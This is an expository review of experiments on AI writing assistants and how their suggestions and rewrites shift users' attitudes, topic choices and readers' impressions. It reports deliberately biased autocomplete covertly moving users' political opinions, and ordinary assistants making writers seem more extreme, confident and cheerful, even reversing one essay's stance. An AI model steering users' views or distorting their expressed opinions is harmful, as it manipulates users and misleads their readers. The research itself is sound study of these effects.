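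The logs and interviews together make it likely that some suggested ideas reach the sentences people write themselves. The interviews include several cases where a writer said a suggestion had started a train of thought. The logs are consistent with this happening often, but neither source gives a reliable estimate of how often.

### Hobbies and jobs in self-introductions

A smaller experiment came closer to the comparison that the logs lack. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website, all with an assistant that offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had trained three versions of GPT-2 on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles. One tended to suggest hobbies and interests, one work and education, and one hospitality. They assigned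 the versions at random.

Eight people saw no suggestions because of a technical fault, which left 192 introductions averaging about 114 words. Two researchers sorted the text by topic and counted the words.

| Assistant's preferred topic | Words on interests | Words on work | Words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

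People wrote roughly twice as much about their interests when the assistant's suggestions favored that topic, and more than twice as much about their work when the suggestions favored work. The difference was less clear for hospitality, which people wrote a lot about anyway because the task called for it.

These assistants also continued the writer's own sentences, but this can't explain the differences between the groups because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. The text people accepted could still explain them, so Poddar and colleagues controlled for the number of words each person accepted. They allowed the assistant's effect to vary with that number, which makes the main estimate apply to someone who accepted nothing. Such a person would write an estimated 9.9 more words about their interests with the interests assistant than with the work assistant (p < .05), which is most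 of the 12.3-word difference between the two groups.

This is better evidence than the logs provide that suggestions change what people type themselves. It isn't conclusive, because people chose how much to accept, and those who accepted little may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers who sorted the text also knew which assistant each person had used, which could have affected how they sorted unclear sentences. Everyone had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the work assistant made people add their jobs to an ordinary introduction or the other assistants made them leave their jobs out.

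A host who works as a nurse and likes hiking could truthfully mention either in these introductions, but the choice may affect guests' impression of the host and whether they decide to trust them.

### Writers' expectations about men and women

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, found that people were selective about suggestions even when writing made-up stories, where nothing can be wrong. This suggests that writers don't accept a suggestion merely because they don't disagree with it. In the experiment, 414 people used their phones to continue short stories from a given opening, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Most had a keyboard that suggested single words, and 74 had no suggestions.

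For each story, the researchers told the keyboard's language model to follow a stereotype or go against it. For the doctor, for example, it suggested words like either "he" or "she". People got both kinds of suggestion across seven stories, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. Another language model then judged the gender of the characters in the 2,865 finished stories, and it mostly agreed with human judges on a sample.

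The table shows how many men people wrote about for every woman.

| Character | No suggestions | Men suggested | Women suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Suggesting women made a clear difference. Men still outnumbered women, though for doctors the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Suggesting men had no significant effect compared with no suggestions. The ratio for presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but these figures imply that each of those two sets of stories had only three women presidents.

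The keyboard had less influence when it suggested female characters because writers were less likely to accept a word that established a character as a woman than one that established the character as a man. The effect size was 0.48 for the detective's partner, 0.44 for the president and 0.18 for the doctor.

Because of this unequal acceptance, balanced suggestions need not lead to balanced stories. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested a man in half of the stories and a woman in the other half, the detective's partner would be a woman in only about 25.5% of all the stories. They assume that this share changes linearly between the two extremes they tested. A real keyboard might also show "he" and "she" side by side, and they expect suggestions of women to have even less effect in that case.

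People most readily accepted the suggestions that changed their stories least. Most people who gave the president a gender made him a man anyway, so tapping "he" only saved them some typing. A company that counted accepted suggestions would conclude that the stereotypical keyboard had more influence, even though the other keyboard changed far more stories.

Writers sometimes also accepted one part of a suggestion and refused another. In 162 of the president stories, the keyboard suggested a threatening leader, but only 8 of those stories ended up with one. When it suggested a threatening woman, people wrote about women more often than they did without suggestions, but made them benevolent.

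In the restaurant study, single-word suggestions had no clear positive or negative sentiment to pass on. But in these stories, one word could still matter a great deal when it decided a fact about a character, such as gender. The effect might be smaller in everyday messages, because someone describing a real appointment already knows whether the doctor was a man or a woman. It may also depend on who is writing. People who rated their English as elementary accepted the most suggestions of any group, so a biased English keyboard would probably influence their writing the most.

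## Attitudes on political issues before and after writing with biased suggestions

The social media experiment's effect on attitudes was hard to interpret because the researchers didn't ask what people thought before they wrote, and no group read the assistant's arguments without using the assistant. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The team included four of the five researchers from the earlier study.

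### Suggestions compared with a list of arguments

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group had inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. The third group had no suggestions but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

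Everyone then answered a survey about testing and several unrelated topics, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess. The scale ran from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help.

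An average shift of half a point could mean that half of the people moved one step, or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other. The first is much more likely, and a step from 2 to 3 only means that a mild opponent became unsure.

The shift was probably a little larger than the one in the social media experiment. If we score the answers there as −1, 0 and +1, the favourable assistant raised the average by 0.18, or 9% of the scale's range. Half a point on the new scale is 12.5% of its range. But the topics differ, and people may hold less firm opinions about standardized tests than about social media, which many of them use every day.

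The assistant also changed attitudes more than the list did, though Dolan doesn't say by how much. About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its text, but their attitudes shifted too. If the three groups were the same size, that 30% was roughly 150 people.

These roughly 150 people chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. The most obvious difference is that they probably included more opponents of testing, since people who disagreed with the assistant in the social media experiment accepted less of its text. If so, a simple comparison of the two groups would understate how far their opinions moved.

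### Opinions measured weeks earlier

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4, and its suggestions supported the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. When one writer typed "In my view," the suggested continuation was that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

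With an earlier answer from each person, the researchers could measure change directly:

effect = (after − before, with the assistant) − (after − before, without it)

The second bracket accounts for ordinary drift in people's answers. Someone who picks 1 on a bad day may pick 2 a few weeks later without having thought about fracking in between. The control group showed no shift, while people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the position it favoured.

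This design doesn't depend on people remembering their earlier opinions. Including both liberal and conservative suggestions also helps separate the effect of their slant from the effect of using an AI at all. If using an AI made people answer more liberally, for example, the conservative suggestions would not have made answers more conservative.

Few people noticed the assistant's influence. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most completely rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

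### Why warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither reduced the shift in attitudes. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

The two cases may differ because people warned about misinformation can look for false claims, but an assistant can be biased even when everything it says is true. For example, courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and a writer who knows the assistant is biased still has no reason to reject that argument. To correct for the bias, the writer would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out and guess how far their own opinion had already moved.

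The wording of the warning may also have mattered, and news reports describe it differently. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Such a notice gives people little reason to doubt an assistant's political balance. A warning that named the favoured side and listed the missing arguments would be a stronger test of whether warnings help.

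Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings didn't make "any dent" in the shift, and also that they didn't "reliably reduce" it. The second description is safer. If there were four equal groups of about 275 people (no assistant, unannounced bias, bias with a warning, and bias with a debriefing), and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, two groups could easily differ by up to 0.17 points by chance. A warning that reduced the shift by a tenth of a point could then have gone unnoticed, but probably not one that removed a shift of half a point.

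Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, points to a similar result from 1997. B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Players who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how they played still felt better and rated their own performance higher than players who got generic feedback.

Knowing about a bias does seem to help people resist persuasion in an open argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. People can easily treat a chatbot that argues against them as an opponent, but an inline suggestion continues the writer's own sentence and gives them no opponent to argue with.

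Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need help at the moment they see a suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks (2026)* describes a display that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. In a think-aloud study, people used it to track what they had reused and to decide when to paraphrase. This may protect a writer's style, but paraphrasing an argument doesn't make it less one-sided. Such a display might well have shown little similarity for the people who accepted none of the testing assistant's suggestions, but their attitudes still shifted.

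As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help. The participants in the second experiment had stated their opinions weeks in advance, but that didn't protect them. Writing out one's reasons just before using the assistant might work better, because the writer could then compare the result with that text.

### Explanations for the change in attitude

Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to find out why attitudes shifted. The simplest explanation is that the assistant gave people information they didn't have. However, a list of the same kind of arguments had less effect, which suggests that new information isn't the whole explanation.

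But people can skim a list and forget it. The suggestions kept appearing as people wrote, each fitted to the current sentence, so people may simply have taken in more from them. A study could check this by showing some people a replay of someone else's session, with the same suggestions at the same moments, and asking for their opinion without having them write.

The other main explanations come from a long dispute in psychology about why people who argue for a position often come to agree with it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when what they have said conflicts with what they believe, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, made the amount of dissonance depend on

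D / (D + C)

where D stands for everything that conflicts with the statement and C for everything that justifies having made it. With invented values of D = 3 and C = 1, the result is 0.75. A better excuse, with C = 9, brings it down to 0.25. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that people will change their minds more when they are paid less.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Later, on a scale from −5 to +5, the students who got $1 rated the tasks at 1.35 on average. Those who got $20 averaged −0.05, and a control group that hadn't told anyone the tasks were fun averaged −0.45. Each group had only 20 people.

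Later researchers usually varied freedom of choice instead of money. People who know they could have refused to write an essay have less of an excuse for what it says. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this version in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 recruits. Two groups of students wrote in favour of an unpopular policy at their university, in most places higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to write. A third group wrote about other policies.

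| Essay | Average attitude before | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| For the unpopular policy, free to refuse | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| For the unpopular policy, instructed | 1.66 | +0.97 |
| About other policies | 1.62 | +0.47 |

Writing in support of the policy made students more favourable to it than writing about something else did (d = 0.31, first group versus third). The reminder made people feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The study therefore supports the claim that writing an argument can change the writer's mind, but casts doubt on the usual explanation.

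Students who wrote for the policy felt more conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But the more conflicted they felt, the less they favoured the policy afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about what the theory predicts about this relationship, since changing their minds might already have relieved the students' discomfort.

Cognitive dissonance doesn't explain the effect of a writing assistant well. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they had little reason to feel uncomfortable. The social psychologist Daryl Bem offered an alternative, self-perception, in which people work out what they think partly from what they have done. Someone with no firm view on fracking might notice that they have written three sentences about jobs and cheap energy and conclude that they must favour it.

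*Dissonance and self-perception (1977)* proposes that dissonance theory applies when people endorse a position they find unacceptable, and self-perception theory when they endorse one they could accept. In the paper's experiment, some people could blame any discomfort on something else in the room or procedure. This prevented attitude change when they had endorsed an unacceptable position but not when they had endorsed an acceptable one.

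That division would put most co-writing under self-perception. However, the experiment measured attitude change by comparing people who had more choice with people who had less, and the amount of choice made no difference in the 39 laboratories. The proposal is plausible, but its original evidence now looks weaker.

Biased scanning is a third possibility. A person who has to argue for one side searches their memory for points in its favour, and those points are still fresh when someone asks for their opinion. Irving Janis and Bert King found in the 1950s that people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with changed their minds more than people who heard a speech or read a prepared one aloud.

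*The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* tested how people search for arguments when they have to defend a view they don't hold. When they had time to hear only half of the available material, they mostly chose arguments for the side they had to defend, but when they had time for all of it, they started with arguments for their own view. An AI writing assistant makes this search partly unnecessary by showing the writer arguments for one side.

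### What people who accepted nothing can tell us

Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggested text, so the shift doesn't require writers to insert the AI's words. Dissonance or self-perception could still explain it, because these people also wrote essays. The replayed writing sessions showed that a writer can reject a suggestion and then write about its topic in their own words. We would need to know how one-sided these people's essays were to tell whether that happened here.

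An older experiment suggests that opinions can change before people write anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, asked 50 students whether college should offer a general or a specialized education. He told each student which side they would have to defend in an essay, had them judge ten arguments from both sides, and then asked for their opinion again, ending the session without having them write the essay.

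Among students who had first preferred a general education, those who expected to defend specialized education averaged 10.15 on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher numbers favoured specialized education. Those who expected to defend their own view averaged 6.87. Students preparing to defend the other side accepted about as many arguments for it as against it, while students preparing to defend their own view mostly accepted arguments they already agreed with. Greenwald therefore thought "biased scanning" was a poor name, because the students defending their own view were the ones who judged the arguments in a biased way.

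Something similar may happen when a suggestion appears. The writer has to consider whether it could be the next sentence of their essay, and so may judge it more generously than they would an item on a list. But unlike Greenwald's students, who knew which side they had to defend, people using the assistant could choose which side to argue.

Greenwald also mentions the idea that people more readily accept arguments that seem to be their own. This could help explain why the assistant had a larger effect than the list, because a suggestion that completes a half-written sentence may feel like something the writer was about to say.

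Biased scanning, in the broad sense of paying more attention to one side's arguments, fits the results best. It can explain why attitudes shifted even in people who accepted no suggestions, and it doesn't require them to feel any discomfort. It can also explain why the suggestions had a larger effect than the list, if writers thought harder about the suggestions. Self-perception could still add to the effect among people who accepted a lot of text and then reread their essay.

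### How long the shift might last

Both experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so people may again have answered to please the researchers or to match their essays. The unrelated survey questions make it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers. The warnings that the assistant was biased also make this less likely, because they strongly hinted at the study's purpose and people's answers still shifted as much as they did without a warning.

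This isn't conclusive, since a hint could make some people more cooperative and others more stubborn. When Greenwald suspected that the students in a preliminary experiment had guessed what he was looking for, he rewrote the instructions to encourage objective judgment. The effect on how students judged the arguments weakened but didn't disappear. Festinger and Carlsmith had a different person collect the ratings, supposedly for an unrelated survey by the psychology department. A survey like that, given weeks after people used a writing assistant, would also show whether the change lasted.

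Older research gives some reason to think a change in attitude could last. Greenwald cites two studies from the 1960s in which people who had argued for a position kept their new opinion longer than people who had only read or heard the arguments. In *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set*, some of the 508 participants read a persuasive message already expecting to pass it on to others. Their changed attitudes lasted better than those of the other participants over periods of two to five months. Someone writing a post is also preparing to tell others something, but usually studies the arguments less deliberately.

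However, the friendlier attitudes that Argyle and colleagues found after their gun-law chats were gone within three months. People also hear about the death penalty or fracking from friends, news and campaigns, and opposing arguments could soon undo the effect of one short essay. Neither experiment tested repeated use.

Science News quotes Naaman as saying that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That number may be realistic for a very close race, but the experiments measured opinions on policies, and many voters support a candidate they disagree with on fracking. To change a result, the shift in opinions would have to last until election day and affect votes, and the assistants people used would have to lean mostly the same way.

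The researchers biased the suggestions deliberately, and companies may not do the same. But an assistant can change political writing even when no one has chosen a side for it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions (2026)* found that AI help made writers seem more opinionated.

The 2023 and 2026 studies share most of their authors, so a replication by an unrelated team would be especially useful. The newer experiments extend the result to five more topics and two later models, so the original finding is unlikely to be a fluke of one question about social media. An outside team might still change how often suggestions appear or how strong their arguments are, which could change the size of the effect considerably.

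## Political opinions drafted and rewritten by general-purpose assistants

In the experiments on social media, standardized testing and fracking, researchers had told the assistant which side to take. Röttger, Hackenburg, Kirk and Summerfield (2026) studied ordinary assistants that nobody had set up to favor a side. Their paper, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, reports five studies with 2,939 writers and nearly 20,000 readers in the United Kingdom.

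The studies measure distortion, a systematic difference between readers' impressions of a writer's own text and their impressions of the AI-assisted version. By this definition, an assistant can change many words without causing distortion, as long as readers' impressions stay the same.

### Two paragraphs from each writer

In the main study, in the summer of 2025, 1,501 adults each received three political statements at random from a list of 100, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. For each statement, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

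Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph on the same statement. The assistant received only one thing from the writer: the rating, the reasons or the finished paragraph. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Another 10,017 people, who were not told about AI, each read ten paragraphs and rated them on 29 points, such as how angry the writer seemed, how clear the text was and how old the writer might be. Each comparison uses two texts on the same subject for the same person, so differences between people can't explain the results.

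The main results exclude the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because they would probably not have sent the AI version. The findings held when the researchers included these cases.

### More hopeful and more extreme

The table shows how the AI versions changed readers' average impression of the writer, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Impression of the writer | Change with AI |
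|---|---|
| Optimism | +9.6 |
| Hope | +9.1 |
| Friendliness | +4.5 |
| Excitement | +4.2 |
| Fear | −0.7 |
| Disgust | −3.5 |
| Anger | −3.7 |
| Confidence | +7.8 |
| Extremity of the political opinion | +4.5 |
| Openness to changing their view | −0.8 |

Writers came across as more cheerful, although the subjects included immigration and healthcare and nobody had asked for a cheerful tone. Hope and optimism shifted more than anger and disgust, possibly because many of the original paragraphs weren't very angry, which would leave less anger to remove.

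The texts were both friendlier and more extreme, two changes that can easily occur together. Suppose Priya writes that a wealth tax might be worth trying, though she worries that rich people would leave. An assistant turns this into a paragraph about how a fair wealth tax would fund better hospitals and bring communities together. The new paragraph is warmer and more hopeful, and it supports the tax more strongly because it omits her doubt.

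The social media experiment did not show whether an assistant without hidden instructions would lean one way or strengthen each writer's existing opinion. The rise in extremity is consistent with strengthening existing opinions, since extremity here means distance from the middle in either direction. This result doesn't rule out that a model also leans to one side on particular issues.

The rise in confidence has an effect size of about 0.35 (the rise divided by the spread of the ratings), which is between small and medium. The largest change was in how informative the text seemed, which rose by 23.4. Clarity rose by 9.5 and relevance by 8.7.

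Readers also guessed that the writers were better educated (odds ratio 5.3), had higher incomes (4.4) and were more likely to be native English speakers (4.1). If a reader had a 30% chance of guessing from Priya's own paragraph that she had a degree, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise the chance to about 69%.

The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in rated confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. Some of this difference may be due to chance. Only about ten people rated each paragraph, so some paragraphs scored low because of harsh raters, and any second version of those would tend to score higher. But confidence ratings also varied less overall for the AI versions (a standard deviation of 20.5 instead of 24.1), so the narrowing is probably real.

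Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. If the AI versions had simply expressed what people meant better than they could themselves, the impressions should have been more accurate.

### From a bare rating to a finished paragraph

The amount of distortion depended on what the assistant was given. The researchers averaged the size of the change, ignoring its direction, over the 20 points that readers had rated from 0 to 100.

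| What the assistant received | Average change |
|---|---|
| Only the agreement rating | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| The full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

An assistant given only someone's agreement rating, such as 70 out of 100, has to invent the reasons, so a large distortion is expected. More surprisingly, giving it the writer's actual reasons hardly helped. A likely explanation is that a list of reasons leaves out the writer's hesitation. Priya's list would include that the rich can afford the tax and that hospitals need money, but her worry about people leaving and the word "might" would appear only in her paragraph.

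Even so, almost half of the distortion remained when the assistant only had to rewrite the writer's finished paragraph. These averages include clarity and informativeness, so we can't tell from them how much of the cheerfulness remained.

The three models hardly differed. Their average distortions were 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6, and no two models shifted any rating significantly in opposite directions. Switching from one to another would therefore not have protected a writer from distortion.

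### Why writers kept the AI version

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. When asked why, 52% of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

The researchers also asked writers how acceptable they would find various distortions, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree that it's okay) to 100. On average, writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8, seeming more informative at 72.5, and seeming politically more extreme at 35.0. They also generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions or background that readers saw in them.

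People objected to many of the distortions but still approved texts that contained them. They could do both because the 4.5-point shift is an average over thousands of paragraphs, and nobody could see it by reading one. A writer can also notice that a paragraph is a little too forceful and still choose it because it is much clearer.

To test whether knowing about the distortions would change people's choices, Röttger and colleagues repeated the writing task with 669 new participants. Most of them saw a disclaimer before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. The disclaimer described unwelcome distortions (for example, that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme), welcome ones, or both.

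None of the disclaimers significantly changed how often people edited the AI text or how often they preferred it. Without a disclaimer, people edited the AI text 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time. With about 160 writers per group and three paragraphs each, the study could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points, but not a large one.

The paper concludes that ignorance probably isn't why people prefer AI writing. That conclusion may go too far, because a disclaimer about what AI tends to do doesn't show Priya what AI did to her paragraph. She would have to find the problem herself, as did people who were given the failed warnings about deliberately slanted suggestions. It might work better to show her where readers would probably place each version on a scale from opposition to support.

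### Instructions and reward models

If warning writers doesn't help, developers could change the assistant. In a third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tested two such changes to reduce the added extremity. They had the assistants work from lists of reasons because these had led to the most added extremity in the main study. Without either change, the added extremity was 7.4 points.

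The simpler remedy was to tell the model, in a 113-word instruction, that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most of them dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. With this instruction, the added extremity fell only to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .08).

The other remedy was reranking, which the restaurant study had used to bias its keyboard's suggestions but which was used here to remove bias. It relied on two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people will rate a text. One used the readers' ratings from the main study to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph. The other predicted, from the writer's reasons, the stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph.

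The assistant wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and the program calculated how much more extreme each one was than the writer's own text would be:

δ = |candidate's stance − 50| − |writer's stance − 50|

It then chose the candidate with the smallest penalty:

penalty = 0.688 × δ if the candidate is more extreme, or 0.448 × |δ| if it is more moderate

The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of distortion, so making someone seem too extreme counts as worse than making them seem too moderate. Suppose the program predicts a stance of 70 for Priya's own text, and that three of the candidates score as follows:

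| Candidate's stance | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | +12 | 8.3 |
| 74 | +4 | 2.8 |
| 65 | −5 | 2.2 |

Of these, the program picks the paragraph at 65, even though 74 is slightly closer to 70. The formula uses only the distance from 50, so a paragraph at 30, which argues against the tax, would get no penalty. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, because an assistant that has Priya's reasons will rarely argue against the tax.

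Reranking cut the added extremity by about 54%, to 3.4 points. The reward models were not very precise. The one that used the writer's reasons was off by 9.3 points on average, more than the distortion it was meant to correct. The method can therefore misjudge a single paragraph, but it works on average because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases with reranking, compared with 58.9% without it. Reranking also removed about 27% of the added confidence and clarity and 17% of the added impression of knowledge, all of which writers had welcomed. Paragraphs that readers find less extreme also tend to seem less confident and less clear to them.

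This gives companies little reason to adopt the remedy. A developer who tested both versions on users would probably keep the one that makes people seem more extreme.

But the trade-off may not be as strict as this one attempt suggests. The program scored candidates only on stance, so it did not favor paragraphs that were both clear and moderate. Extremity correlated only moderately with clarity (0.52) and more weakly with seeming knowledgeable (0.28). A reward model that also scored clarity might keep more of what writers liked.

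### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies, in June 2026, tested whether the distortions affect what readers do and believe. Both used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, each made up of a writer's own paragraph and the AI version. Röttger and colleagues selected the 200 pairs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

In the trust study, 802 readers played a game with real money. They received 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and decided how much to give its writer. They were told that the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more shows more trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence for the high-distortion pairs and 0.58 pence for the low-distortion ones.

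In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a political statement before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points for high-distortion pairs and was not significant for low-distortion pairs.

The paper concludes from this that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance as such. The experiments don't quite show that, because the researchers selected the pairs instead of randomly assigning some texts to be more distorted. AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion group probably contained more poor human paragraphs, which are easy to surpass in persuasiveness.

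The measure of distortion also included clarity and informativeness. If a reader trusts Priya more because her AI-assisted paragraph explains how the tax would work, that added trust would count as an effect of distortion, even if her apparent stance hadn't changed. Researchers could separate the effects of clarity from those of stance and tone by comparing AI paragraphs that are equally clear but differ in how extreme or cheerful they are.

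Still, the results matter because readers can't tell how much of a good impression to credit to the writer. They also agree with the smart-reply experiments, in which partners judged people more favourably when those people used AI without the partners' knowledge.

### Rewriting without being asked for a new tone

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model only edits a finished text. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after getting an expert's comments, and the researchers had three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku) revise the same drafts with the same comments.

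The students' revisions changed the share of emotional words by less than 5% in most categories. In the models' revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, so the essays became more emotional in both directions, but more so in the positive. For example, an essay with four positive and two negative words per hundred would have 5.8 and 2.6 after increases of 45% and 30%, widening the gap from 2 to 3.2.

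The paper also warns that asking for minimal or grammar-only edits doesn't prevent large changes, but the evidence for this is mixed. The "minimal" prompt actually told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is more than a minimal edit. Grammar-only requests changed the essays much less. On one measure of change in meaning, gpt-5-mini, working without the expert's comments, moved the essays by 0.240 with the "minimal" prompt and 0.051 with the grammar prompt.

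A grammar edit can still reverse a writer's position. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. After claude-haiku edited the grammar, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In many of these tests, the models had the expert's comments about content, so they may have been acting on those comments as well as correcting grammar.

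Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had small, freely available models edit short texts, using requests that people might make before sending a message. They then used other programs to rate how hostile, polite or sad the results seemed. When asked only to fix grammar, the models changed 2–6% of the words and left almost all of these signals intact.

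When prompted to "polish" messages, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, changed 36% of the words and removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. For example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

To measure what was lost, Chen and Chen compared how well a program's ratings matched human ratings of the original messages before and after polishing:

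retention = correlation after polishing / correlation before polishing

For hostility, this ratio was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. A similar calculation for whether a message was positive, negative or neutral gave 100%. So a polished complaint was still recognisable as a complaint, but it was hard to tell how hostile its writer had been. This fits the fall in anger and disgust in the political paragraphs, though programs judged the messages here, and people might notice subtler signs.

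Polishing didn't always make messages sound happier. The programs scored polished messages as more empathetic but also more distressed, especially when the originals had been calm. *CLEAR* (2025) found that when models rewrote arguments, the English texts became more negative and only the German ones became more positive.

How rewriting changes sentiment probably depends on the type of text. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), rewriting made people's emails more formal and more empathetic, including curt or annoyed ones. An annoyed email can easily be made warmer, but an argument against something may become more negative when a model states it more forcefully.

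Models can also be lenient when the task is to criticise. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a large AI conference, with one human review and one AI-generated review of each paper, as identified by a detection program. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's summary calls this a full point, but the averages differ by only 0.3.)

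One of their results seems to contradict the added extremity. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Essays that took no side were 69% more common among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among people without one. The heavy users also felt their essays were less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them.

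The models had different tasks in the two studies. In the political study, the model always received a position to argue for. Someone who asks a chatbot whether money brings happiness hasn't given it a position, and it will often describe both sides. The heavy users had also chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have had no strong view to begin with. An assistant may therefore strengthen a writer's opinion if given one, and otherwise return a balanced essay.

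### Tests of newer models

The three assistants in the political study date from 2025, and newer models might edit more faithfully. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking. Some prompts asked the model to improve the story, some only to rewrite it, and some to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone.

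All three models changed 13 features of style in the same direction. For example, they used longer words, fewer contractions and fewer words like "I" and "my". Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't reverse them. The instruction to preserve a political stance had a somewhat smaller effect, reducing the added extremity by about 16%, but the two measures are too different for a strict comparison.

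Van Nuenen found that more recent models from three companies still shift different people's writing towards a shared style, even when instructed not to. The study measured features of the text, not readers' impressions, so it doesn't show whether newer models still make people seem more hopeful or more extreme.

### Whether human ratings cause the cheerful tone

Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely come from training on human ratings. In this training, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick the more confident or upbeat answer, the language model will learn to be confident and upbeat.

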